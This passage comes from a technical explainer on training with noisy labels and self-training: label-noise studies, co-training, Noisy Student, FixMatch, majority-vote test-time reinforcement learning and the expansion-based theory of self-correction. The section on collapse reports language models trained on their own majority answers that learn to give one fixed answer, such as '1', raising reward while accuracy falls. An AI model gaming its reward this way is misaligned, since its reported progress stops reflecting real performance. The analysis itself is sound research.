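| Plesner and colleagues, programming | Marks inverted at random, redrawn each time | 20%; 30% | Less than 1 point lost; 2 points lost |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen, mathematics and science | The model's most common wrong answer | Up to 70% | Most of the gain kept |
| Rahman and colleagues, Llama, mathematics and science | The same | 50% | Clear loss |
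| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Wrong answers from the model | 10%; 100% | 1.5% lost; 8.5–10% lost |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries, five models | Human errors | 62% | 5.7–12.1% lost |
| Yang and colleagues, mathematics | Wrong answers the model gives | 10%; 90% | Scores 38.2%; 21.7% (24.8% before training) |

Some of the disagreement is about wording. Zhu and Kang conclude that no noise level is safe, but the performance loss they report at 10% noise is small enough that others might call the result robust. The kind of noise also matters. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, so the errors on a question could cancel over several passes, whereas a wrong reference answer repeats the same error each time.

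The effect of noise also depends on which wrong answers the data contain. When Yang and colleagues used wrong answers that the model would almost never give, the score with 10% noise was 44.5%, compared with 38.2% for wrong answers it did give. If the model never produces the wrong reference answer, it is never rewarded for it, so it learns nothing from that question but doesn't learn the error either. If the reference answer is one of the model's own mistakes, training rewards the mistake. In supervised fine-tuning, every wrong answer in the data adds to the loss, whether or not the model would have given it.

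These differences don't fully explain why the results disagree. Like Zhu and Kang, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics with wrong answers from the models themselves, but only Rahman and colleagues found that the models could tolerate a majority of wrong answers. The studies also used different problems and model sizes, and Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others, but none of the experiments isolates the cause of the disagreement.

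### What early learning requires

Early learning protects a student only if the errors are scattered. Systematic errors are themselves a pattern, and their effects on the network add up. If 70% of huskies have the label "wolf", the husky examples together push the network towards "wolf" from the first step. Stopping training early may still help if the network learns what dogs look like in general before it learns to tell huskies apart. But it can't help when the error is easier to learn than the truth, as with mistakes that a model already tends to make. Only three passes over its wrong answers were enough to do large damage to Zhu and Kang's model.

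Even with scattered errors, training must stop after only a few passes, because each pass gives the network another chance to memorise them. The developer can't use the training loss to decide when to stop, since it keeps falling during memorisation. Rewards can mislead in the same way. Zhu and Kang's model received on average 149% more reward for wrong answers than for right ones, because the wrong answers were its own. When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model as the verifier, the marks it gave the student kept rising while the student's true score fell from 70.4% to 65.2%.

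The usual solution is to stop training when accuracy on held-out examples peaks. If their labels are trustworthy, a few hundred examples can be enough. With 500, a measured accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Noisy held-out labels can also work if their errors are symmetric and random, because such errors don't change which classifier scores best. Memorisation also lowers accuracy on the noisy held-out labels, because a label error memorised from one training photograph doesn't recur on the held-out ones.

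This fails if the held-out labels share the systematic errors of the training labels. With the same mix of photographs and label errors as the earlier husky example, a perfect classifier disagrees with 25% of the held-out labels, but one that calls every husky a wolf disagrees with only 21%, so the worse classifier scores better. If the teacher is a fixed model that is right 80% of the time, a perfect student agrees with 80% of the teacher's held-out labels, while a copy of the teacher agrees with 100%. A developer who relied on that score would keep training until the student had learned the teacher's mistakes.

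## Self-training: how it works and what it has achieved

In self-training, the teacher is an earlier version of the student. The developer usually has a small set of examples with true labels and many more inputs without any. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples. This is the first teacher.
2. Use the teacher to label the other inputs.
3. Optionally, drop the pseudolabels to which the teacher gives a low probability.
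4. Train a student on the true labels and the remaining pseudolabels, usually after altering the inputs at random.
5. Make the student the next teacher and repeat from step 2.

The unlabelled inputs add variety that the small labelled set lacks, and the true labels keep correcting the student in every round. The filter in step 3 leaves fewer but more accurate pseudolabels, and later rounds can add more because a better teacher is confident about more inputs. Amini and colleagues warn that without a filter, the first round would label everything and produce a classifier no better than the original. But a very strict filter relies heavily on the teacher's confidence, which may be misleading if the teacher was trained on few labelled examples.

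The alterations in step 4 give the student something to learn. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher and is given the same inputs, its answers already match the pseudolabels, so training can only make it more confident in them. Suppose the teacher recognises a cat by its face, and the student gets the label "cat" with a version of the photograph without the face. The student has to use the fur and tail. It may then recognise cats in other photographs where no face is visible and the teacher fails. Training on altered inputs in this way is a form of consistency regularization, which penalises a model for giving different answers to similar inputs, such as two versions of a photograph.

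### Co-training

Two classifiers can also teach each other. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) uses two classifiers to sort university web pages, for instance by whether they belong to faculty members. One classifier learns from the words on each page, and the other from the words in links that point to it. The phrase "research interests" on a page suggests that it belongs to a faculty member, and so does a link to it that reads "my advisor". Each classifier then labels new pages for the other to train on.

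Their theory assumes that either view alone is enough to determine the class and that, among pages of the same class, the words on the page are independent of the words in the links. The second assumption makes one classifier's mistakes random noise in the other's training labels. Suppose the link classifier misses 30% of faculty pages and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. It is then equally likely to miss a faculty page whatever words the page contains. The page classifier therefore trains on labels whose errors depend only on the true class, and at these rates the right label is still the most common one for every kind of page.

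Blum and Mitchell proved that under these assumptions, co-training can use unlabelled examples alone to turn a classifier only slightly better than chance into an almost perfect one. The proof requires that the correct rule be of a kind that an algorithm can learn despite random label errors. They doubted that real web pages fully satisfy the independence assumption. For example, if few students link to retired professors as "my advisor", the link classifier will tend to miss pages that contain the word "emeritus", and the page classifier can learn this systematic error.

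They also described the method as a graph. Each distinct page text and each distinct link text is a dot, and two dots are connected if their texts occur together. If either view alone determines the class, all dots that are connected, directly or through others, must share a class, so one true label gives the class of the whole group. Yarowsky's program for the word "plant" fits this description, with the document as one view and the surrounding words as the other. Later theory replaces the two views with neighbouring inputs in general.

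### Noisy Student and FixMatch

The best-known success of self-training at scale is Noisy Student, which Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. They trained a teacher on ImageNet and used it to label images from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million photographs, ignoring its existing labels. After dropping labels with a confidence of 0.3 or less and balancing the classes, they had 130 million training images, of which 81 million were distinct. They trained the student on these and on ImageNet with its true labels. During training, they distorted the student's images and switched off random parts of its network, while the teacher had labelled clean images with its whole network active.

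After three rounds, the largest network correctly classified 88.4% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 85.5% for the same network trained only on the true labels. The gain was much larger on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, where accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%.

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of the noise by removing it from the student's training on unlabelled images, in a single round that used a smaller network as both teacher and student.

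| Model | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained on true labels only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Student with all the noise | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without distorted images | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Student without any noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |

Removing the noise eliminated the gain with the smaller set and left about a quarter of it with the larger one. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to the randomness of training. These gaps are small, but they are in the same direction in both columns. The experiment shows that the student outperformed its teacher, but not whether it was more accurate than its pseudolabels. Many of the JFT photographs show things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, so the accuracy of the pseudolabels isn't well defined.

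*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) merged the teacher and student into one network that labels images as it trains. The network classifies a slightly shifted or mirrored photograph. If it gives some class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label for a heavily distorted version of the same photograph. With 250 true labels, 25 per class, this method reached 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary pseudo-labelling, which also uses a confidence threshold but doesn't require predictions for the two versions to agree, reached 50.2%.

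### Confirmation bias

Ordinary pseudo-labelling can do badly because wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves, a problem researchers call confirmation bias. The network trains on its own mistake and gives the same wrong label with more confidence in the next round. Once this has happened, a confidence filter offers little protection, because the wrong labels pass it too.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They gave a network 500 true labels from CIFAR-10 and had it relabel the remaining photographs after every pass through the data. After each pass, they took the photographs that it got wrong and averaged

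−(1/K) Σₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the probability the network gives to class *k* and K is the number of classes. This measure is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, and it grows as the network becomes certain of one class. It rose sharply during training, so the network was becoming more certain of its wrong answers. Its final error rate was 52.4%. A similar network trained on the 500 true labels alone had an error rate of 43.6%, so the pseudolabels may have done more harm than good, although the two set-ups weren't identical.

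Two changes reduced confirmation bias. The first, called mixup, trains the network on blends of two photographs with a matching blend of their labels, which makes its predictions less certain. The second puts at least 16 true labels in every batch of 100, instead of about one. Mixup alone cut the error to 32.1%, the second change alone cut it to 35.1%, and both together cut it to 13.7%. With 4,000 true labels, the method without either change had an error of only 11.4%, so confirmation bias does the most damage when the first teacher is poor.

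### Language models that train on their own majority answers

A language model can produce pseudolabels by voting. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question 64 times and its most common final answer becomes the pseudolabel. Training then rewards the answers that match the pseudolabel. The model keeps voting as it trains, so each updated student becomes the next teacher. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions, without seeing the correct answers.

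Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of 500 problems. Some gain was expected, because a model that learns to give its majority answer in a single attempt will match the vote. But on MATH-500 the student also outperformed the vote that produced its first pseudolabels, since the original model scored only 66.4% when voting over 64 answers per problem.

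These gains may not all reflect better mathematics. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that Qwen models improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. A Llama model's average score over four tests rose from 26.8% to 35.0%, a smaller but still clear gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on a test of graduate-level science questions.

The AIME result is surprising because the voted answer was right on only 37% of the problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the voted answer and rightly earned nothing, even when the voted answer was wrong. But the 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are, because when the voted answer is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong and any right answer earns nothing.

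### When the most common answer is wrong

The table shows how often a majority vote is right on a question with two possible answers. More samples help only if the model already gives the right answer more than half the time.

| Samples in the vote | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

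In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) bound the chance that a vote over *m* samples misses the model's more probable answer. If the model gives the right answer with probability *q*, this chance is at most exp(−2*m*(*q* − 1/2)²), which shrinks quickly as *m* grows. The pseudolabels' error rate then approaches the share of questions on which the model's more probable answer is wrong, and more samples can't reduce it further.

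*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities are much more common on hard questions. Some training algorithms amplify the effect of these wrong majorities. GRPO, which Zuo and colleagues used, pushes the model towards each rewarded answer with a strength of √((1 − *f*)/*f*), where *f* is the share of answers that earn the reward. The strength is 0.33 if 90% of the answers agree, but 3 if only 10% agree, so the least reliable votes have the strongest effect per answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the winning answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. This removes weak majorities, but still rewards wrong answers that are popular enough to meet both conditions.

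However, a wrong vote on a question doesn't necessarily teach the model that wrong answer. All questions in a batch change the same parameters, and Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. It matters more whether the errors on different questions push the parameters in the same direction. When they inverted 20% of the marks at random, the average direction of the training step stayed the same. When they inverted the same share by a common rule, penalising the longest right answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the step lost most of its agreement with the correct direction. The errors from majority votes behaved like the random ones.

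Self-training can correct some of a model's wrong majority answers. Wilson and colleagues took 66 hard problems on which Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was wrong, then trained the model on other problems. After 20 training steps, its most common answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling would explain.

Even so, majority training mostly improved single answers. On MATH-500, it raised their accuracy by 23.7 points, but it raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers by only 2.6. Training on true answers raised the two accuracies by 26.2 and 9.9 points. In this experiment, majority training mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answers it could already find by voting.

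### Collapse

Longer training can destroy these gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers and tested it on separate competition problems. With two of the three training sets, its best score matched that of a model trained on true answers. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, it kept pace with that model at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while its reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

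Always giving the same answer earns the highest possible reward, because the method rewards agreement among a model's answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an especially clear case, in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to everything. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer is 1. A larger batch can't cancel this error, because every question can reinforce it.

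*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested various rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, and all of them eventually led to collapse, whatever the training settings. The model improved before collapsing if its confident answers tended to be right. Collapse may not occur when the set of questions is small. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 AIME problems, it settled on one answer to each problem and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training then stops changing the model because all its answers to a problem earn the same reward.

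On DAPO, three precautions helped. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training at peak accuracy by checking the model on a held-out 1% of the problems, although this requires true answers. Training only on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities needed no true answers and prevented collapse for at least three passes through the data. Taking all the pseudolabels from the original model also kept training stable, because the student could no longer raise its reward by changing the vote. Accuracy was then about the same as the best reached with changing labels. This last precaution may have a drawback, since Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current one but gave a much weaker push in the right direction.

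## The expansion and separation assumptions

Self-training can correct a wrong label if enough nearby inputs are labelled correctly. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a theorem about neural networks. The theorem requires two assumptions about the data. Expansion means that every small set of inputs within a class has a neighbourhood several times its size. Separation means that inputs of different classes are almost never neighbours. If both hold and the student gives neighbours the same answer, the student makes fewer errors than its teacher.

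Methods that learn from unlabelled data have long relied on the underlying idea that two inputs in the same dense region of the data belong to the same class, as Amini and colleagues explain. Earlier theorems of this kind mostly covered linear models, or needed a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

### Neighbours, expansion and separation

The definitions start from a set of transformations, such as cropping or mirroring a photograph. For an input *x*, the set B(*x*) contains everything within a small distance *r* of some transformed version of *x*. Two inputs are neighbours if these sets overlap:

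N(*x*) = {*x*′ : B(*x*) ∩ B(*x*′) ≠ ∅}.

Photographs of two different cars can be neighbours if a close crop of a tyre from one looks almost the same as a crop from the other. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains all the neighbours of its members.

For a simpler example, let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 100, all equally likely. Numbers below 50 belong to class A and the rest to class B. If B(*x*) contains all numbers within 1 of *x*, two numbers are neighbours when they are at most 2 apart.

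Write Pᵢ(V) for the share of class *i* that lies in V. The class satisfies (*a*, *c*)-expansion if

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{*c* Pᵢ(V), 1}

for every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ *a*. On the number line, the numbers from 0 to 5 make up 10% of class A. Their neighbourhood runs from 0 to 7, which is 14% of the class, so the expansion factor *c* for sets of up to 10% is only 1.4. A set in the middle of the class would grow on both sides, but the definition has to hold for the worst set.

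A set grows by a larger factor when it is smaller or when the space has more dimensions. *Cost-Sensitive Self-Training for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Metrics* (2023) gives the example of a cube with side *l* in *d* dimensions, whose neighbourhood is a cube with side *l* + 1. The cube therefore grows by a factor of (1 + 1/*l*)^*d*. With a side of 10, the factor is 1.1 in one dimension and about 6.7 in 20. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, so large factors are at least plausible.

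An input *x* fails separation if anything in B(*x*) belongs to a different class from *x*, and μ is an upper limit on the share of inputs that fail. On the number line, the numbers between 49 and 51 fail, so μ is about 2%.

The inconsistency of a student G, written R(G), is likewise the share of inputs *x* for which G's prediction changes somewhere in B(*x*). Consistency regularization adds a penalty for this inconsistency to the training objective.

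### Why neighbours can correct errors

Suppose a teacher mislabels ten inputs of a class, and the expansion factor is 6. The neighbourhood of the ten then contains at least 60 inputs of the class, including the ten themselves. At least 50 inputs in the neighbourhood therefore have correct labels.

A student that never changes its answer within any B(*x*) must give two neighbours the same answer, because they have at least one version in common. If it keeps the ten errors, it is also wrong on the 50 correctly labelled neighbours and contradicts 50 labels. If it corrects the errors, it contradicts only ten. Training to agree with the labels therefore favours correcting the errors, even though the student is not told which labels are wrong.

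The argument fails if the ten inputs form an isolated cluster, with no neighbours except one another. The student can then keep all ten errors without contradicting any label or giving neighbours different answers. Correcting them would contradict ten labels, so training favours the errors. The cluster's neighbourhood is the cluster itself, which gives an expansion factor of 1.

Consistency can add errors when the teacher mislabels most of a cluster, as averaging did when most people called huskies wolves. Suppose 100 photographs of huskies are connected to one another through shared neighbours but not to photographs of other dogs, and the teacher labels 60 of them "wolf". A student that must give all 100 the same label contradicts the teacher least by choosing "wolf", which raises the number of errors from 60 to 100.

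Real classes may well contain separate clusters. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, give dog breeds as an example and assume expansion only within each group. The teacher's most common answer must then be correct in every group, which rules out the huskies with 60 wrong labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) lists inherited systematic errors of this kind as one reason students of weak teachers still do worse than students trained on true labels.

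### What the theorem guarantees

Let ā be the teacher's error rate on the class where it does worst. The theorem of Wei and colleagues requires ā to be below 1/3, and sets of up to that size to expand by a factor above 3 in every class. In the formula, *c* is the smaller of this factor and 1/ā, because no neighbourhood can be larger than the whole class. The theorem then guarantees that

student error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × teacher error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ.

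With a teacher error of 10% in each class, *c* = 6 and μ = 0.5%, the student's error is at most 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%. The table shows how the guarantee changes with *c* for the same teacher.

| Expansion factor *c* | Highest possible student error at μ = 0.5% | μ at which the guaranteed gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.0% | 1.25% |
| 6 | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.5% |

At *c* = 3, the first term equals the teacher's error, which is why the theorem requires *c* > 3. The limit on ā applies to each class, so a teacher that gets 40% of one class wrong doesn't qualify, even if its average error is 10%.

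The guarantee holds for the student that minimises

(*c* + 1)/(*c* − 1) × disagreement with the pseudolabels + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × R(G) − teacher error.

The last term is the same for every student, so it doesn't affect which one is best. At *c* = 6, the weights are 1.4 for disagreement and 2.4 for inconsistency.

### How the proof works

The core of the proof is a more careful version of the counting argument, which also covers students that correct only some of the errors. Suppose again that there are ten wrong labels and *c* = 6, and that the student is perfectly consistent and contradicts ten labels in total, as a perfect student would.

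1. Let *v* be the number of the teacher's errors that the student keeps. They have at least 6*v* neighbours in their class, and at most ten of these have wrong labels. The student is therefore wrong on at least 6*v* − 10 correctly labelled inputs.
2. The student also contradicts the 10 − *v* wrong labels that it corrects. Together, that makes at least (6*v* − 10) + (10 − *v*) = 5*v* contradicted labels. Since the total is ten, *v* is at most 2.
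3. Let *w* be the number of correctly labelled inputs that the student gets wrong. It contradicts at least (10 − *v*) + *w* labels, and the total is ten, so *w* can't be larger than *v*.

The student makes at most four errors where the teacher made ten. This is the factor 2/(*c* − 1) = 0.4 in the theorem.

Real students aren't perfectly consistent, so the full proof applies the count only where the student is consistent and treats the remaining inputs as possible errors. It shows that any student's error rate is at most the value of the training objective.

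The proof compares the student that minimizes the objective with a perfect classifier. A perfect classifier disagrees with the pseudolabels exactly where the teacher is wrong, and it is inconsistent on less than a share μ of the inputs. Putting these values into the objective gives the bound in the theorem. The student's objective value can't be higher than the perfect classifier's, so its error can't exceed the bound. This assumes that training finds the best of all possible classifiers, which no real training method guarantees.

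The inequality holds for every classifier, including the teacher. The teacher agrees with all its own labels, so its inconsistency must be at least (*c* − 1)/*c* times its error rate, or 8.3% in the example. If a teacher makes mistakes but never changes its answer under the chosen transformations, its errors can't expand enough, and the theorem doesn't apply.

The teacher's error appears in the bound because the objective lets the student trade consistency for agreement with the labels. Cai and colleagues instead chose, among students whose inconsistency is at most μ, the one that agrees best with the teacher. Their bound doesn't contain the teacher's error. If *c* is at least 2 and the groups are equally common in training and testing, the student's error is at most 24μ/γ, where γ is the smallest lead of the right answer in any group. For a teacher that is right on 90% of every group in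 a two-class problem, γ is 0.8. The bound is then 15% at μ = 0.5%, which is worse than the teacher's 10%, but only 0.3% at μ = 0.01%. At μ = 0.01% and *c* = 6, the theorem of Wei and colleagues still allows an error of about 4%.

### Finding the classes without pseudolabels

Another theorem by Wei and colleagues covers training without a teacher. The goal is to find the most consistent classifier that assigns enough inputs to every class. Without the requirement on class sizes, a classifier that labeled every input "cat" would be perfectly consistent. The share of inputs that the classifier assigns to each class must be more than max{2/(*c* − 1), 2} times the classifier's inconsistency, and the share of inputs in the smallest true class must be more than the same multiple of μ.

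Sets of up to half of each class must expand, but any factor above 1 is enough. The error rate is then at most

max{*c*/(*c* − 1), 2} × μ,

which is 1% for *c* = 6 and μ = 0.5%. This counts errors after matching the classifier's groups to the true classes in the best possible way. The classifier can separate cats from dogs, but it can't know which group people call "cat". A few true labels can settle that, much as one label settles a whole connected group of web pages in co-training.

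The guarantee is stronger without a teacher for two reasons. First, the theorem without a teacher assumes that much larger sets expand. Second, pseudolabels can do harm, since in the worst case the student amplifies the teacher's mistakes. The stricter requirement of an expansion factor above 3 accounts for this possibility.

### Expansion in the distribution but not in the training set

Expansion concerns all the inputs that could occur, and it normally fails for the training examples alone. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions, with variance 1/*d* in every direction. B(*x*) contains all points within 1/(2√*d*) of *x*.

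With 10,000 dimensions, two points are neighbours if they are at most 0.01 apart. Two random examples from the same class are typically about 1.4 apart, so practically no training example has another as its neighbour. The centres of two classes can be much closer than 1.4, because a gap of order √(log *d*)/√*d*, or roughly 0.03 here, is enough to make μ very small. Grouping the examples by distance would therefore fail.

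The distribution as a whole still expands. Its standard deviation in any single direction is also 0.01, so the distance between neighbours equals one standard deviation. Among all sets that contain a given share of a Gaussian, the one with the smallest neighbourhood is everything on one side of a flat cut. If that set contains half of the class, moving the cut outward by one standard deviation raises its share to 84%. If it contains 10%, the share rises to 39%, an expansion factor of 3.9. The same argument works for more complicated classes if a function that doesn't stretch or shrink distances too much can turn a Gaussian into them.

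A student can benefit from neighbours outside its training set because a network doesn't learn each point separately. If it gives consistent answers around the training examples, it may also do so around new ones. Wei and colleagues proved a bound on how much less consistent a network can be on new inputs than on its training examples. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, and it is smaller for networks whose answers stay the same under small disturbances to every layer. In favourable cases, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, an advantage that methods relying on the nearest training example don't have.

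### Tests on images

Because expansion is a property of the whole distribution, it is hard to test on real photographs. Wei and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator, so they could search among all the images it can produce. They trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each of ten classes, such as dogs, cars and boats. It misclassified 6.3% of new images.

They then took 200 other images per class and searched for a similar image that the classifier got wrong. They found one within a fixed distance for 20% of the images, and it usually looked almost the same as the original. The wrongly labelled images thus had a neighbourhood about 3.2 times their own size, just above the factor of 3 in the theorem. However, the test measured the neighbourhood of all the errors together, while the theorem requires every smaller set of errors to expand too, so the test could miss an isolated cluster.

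Next, they trained a student on the classifier's labels for 10,000 new images per class, with a consistency penalty. The student's error rate was 4.3%. The theorem would guarantee an error rate of at most 5.7% if every set of errors expanded by a factor of 3.2 and separation were perfect. Excluding neighbours almost identical to the original image, the student was right on 67% of the wrongly labelled neighbours from the search. It corrected more of those that were closer to the original. This pattern supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the overall gain does.

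A further experiment added the parts of the theory to the training method one at a time. In each of six pairs of image collections, the teacher learned from true labels in one collection and then labelled the other. For the consistency penalty, this experiment searched for the small change to an image that most alters the network's output, and penalised the difference. The next step also disturbs the network's inner layers, to make consistency carry over to new images. The last step lets the student ignore some of the worst-fitting pseudolabels and become confident in its own answers instead. The table shows the accuracy on the second collection for three of the pairs and the average over all six.

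| Training method | Handwritten digits → house numbers | Handwritten digits → digits on coloured backgrounds | Artificial → real traffic signs | Average of six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 35.8% | 57.3% | 77.8% | 66.9% |
| Student, pseudolabels only | 38.3% | 60.7% | 85.7% | 71.6% |
| + consistency penalty | 41.7% | 79.8% | 90.5% | 77.6% |
| + disturbed inner layers | 42.5% | 81.4% | 93.0% | 78.8% |
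| + ignoring some pseudolabels | 46.8% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 82.8% |
| All of these, but no pseudolabels | 20.6% | 28.9% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

Every addition helped on every pair. Training on consistency alone, without the pseudolabels, made the model worse than the teacher on five of the six pairs. In three pairs, the student improved even though the teacher was wrong on more than 40% of the images, well above the theorem's limit of 1/3. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for a gain but not necessary.

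The scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used true labels from the second collection to choose the learning rate and when to stop training. Most of the scores also come from a single training run.

### Consistency as a condition on the student

The theorem depends on a consistency penalty that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Without it, the student can copy the teacher. In the example with ten wrong labels, the student would learn the ten errors as exceptions and answer their neighbours correctly.

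A student may still be consistent without a penalty, because networks tend to treat similar inputs alike. In the experiment with six pairs, pseudolabels alone raised average accuracy by almost 5 points. The inequality behind the theorem holds however the student was trained. Suppose the teacher's error is 10%, *c* is 6, and a student disagrees with 8% of the labels and is inconsistent on 2% of the inputs. Its error is then at most 1.4 × 8% + 2.4 × 2% − 10% = 6%. Without a penalty, however, the theory does not guarantee that the inconsistency will be that low.

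The measure of inconsistency is also strict, because one changed answer anywhere in B(*x*) counts as a failure. A student that changes its answer on one in every thousand versions of each photograph is consistent 99.9% of the time, but its R(G) is 100%, which makes the bound useless. Developers also can't check every version of an input. They can search for one that changes the answer, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

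Lang and colleagues object that students often outperform their teachers without any training against worst-case changes, and that such training has helped little in experiments. They relax the condition to require robustness to most neighbours instead of all.

### Inputs with several true classes

The theory assumes that each input has exactly one true class. Many ImageNet photographs violate this assumption because they show several objects. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that 33.3% of the images in its new annotation have more than one correct label, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier efforts.

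Cropping makes this a problem for separation. If a photograph of a desk also shows a computer screen, a close crop may contain only the screen. The photograph and the crop then have different true classes, so the photograph counts towards μ. If crops could isolate another object in a tenth of the photographs with several labels, μ would be above 3%. In the example with a 10% teacher error and *c* = 6, the guaranteed gain disappears once μ reaches 2.5%.

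### The strength of the transformations

Stronger transformations make neighbourhoods larger, which raises *c*, but they can also connect different classes. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) measured both effects on CIFAR-10 in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*. They trained networks without labels to give two crops of the same photograph similar internal representations, then trained a linear classifier on those representations. They counted two photographs as linked if an already trained network gave similar representations to any crop of one and any crop of the other.

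| Share of the photograph in each crop | Links between photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | Almost none | 25% |
| 8–100% | 96.4% within a class | 75% |
| 1–3% | 87.6% between classes | 29% |

Consistency gives almost no information about which photographs belong together when cropping is very weak. With very strong cropping, the links join different classes nearly as often as random pairs would, which is about 90% of the time for ten equally common classes.

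The best augmentation strength can differ between classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained networks on ImageNet with crops of different sizes. Strong cropping improved average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes by about 5 points. For example, close crops of cars look like photographs from the class "wheel", so the network learns to label wheels as cars. Part of the drop arose because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even when several are correct. When the researchers accepted any correct label, the drop shrank to about 1 point. Some classes still lost more than 4 points, and the remedy was to use weaker cropping on the class causing the confusion, such as cars in the wheel example.

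Small changes can break separation too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also tested a network that is provably correct on 87% of test digits even when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 40% of the full range. They altered digits by hand within that limit, and most then looked like different digits to people. The network agreed with people on only 12% of the altered digits, because it kept giving the original label to digits whose class had changed.

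Choosing the right neighbourhoods is therefore hard. Tramèr and colleagues proved that defining a distance measure that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. The theorem assumes less, since it allows a small μ and doesn't require all members of a class to be close. But a developer who doesn't know the true classes can't confirm that a chosen set of transformations keeps them apart.

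## Weaker forms of expansion, and attempts to measure it in text

Wei and colleagues' theorem requires every small set of inputs within a class to expand. It also treats a student as inconsistent at an input if even one version of that input changes the student's answer. Lang and colleagues relax both conditions, and their theory also covers teachers that leave most inputs unlabelled. They also tried to measure expansion in real text.

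Their example is again the rule that labels film reviews positive for "incredible" and negative for "horrible". The more frequent word decides the label, and a review stays unlabelled if the counts are equal. Two reviews are neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. The rule mislabels a negative review that calls the film "an incredible burden" to watch, but a paraphrase that calls it "a horrible burden" gets the right label.

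### Which sets have to expand

The theorem of Wei and colleagues does not apply if even ten mislabelled inputs form a cluster with no outside neighbours. But such a cluster does harm only if the student can get those ten inputs wrong and the surrounding ones right, and many models can't. A linear classifier, for example, separates its inputs with one flat boundary, so it can't pick out ten arbitrary inputs. Lang and colleagues therefore require expansion only for sets that could be exactly the inputs that some student of the chosen kind gets right, or exactly those it gets wrong.

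For pseudolabel correction, the sets of right answers matter. Take the labelled inputs of one true class, and let U be the correctly labelled inputs on which some student is right and consistent. The condition is

P(N(U) | wrongly labelled) > *c* · P(U | correctly labelled)

for every such U that contains more than a share *q* of the correctly labelled inputs. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and a student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled inputs. Those inputs then have neighbours among at least 72% of the wrongly labelled ones. This *c* compares two shares and lies between 0 and 1, so it isn't on the same scale as the expansion factors above 3 in the earlier theorem.

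### Robust expansion

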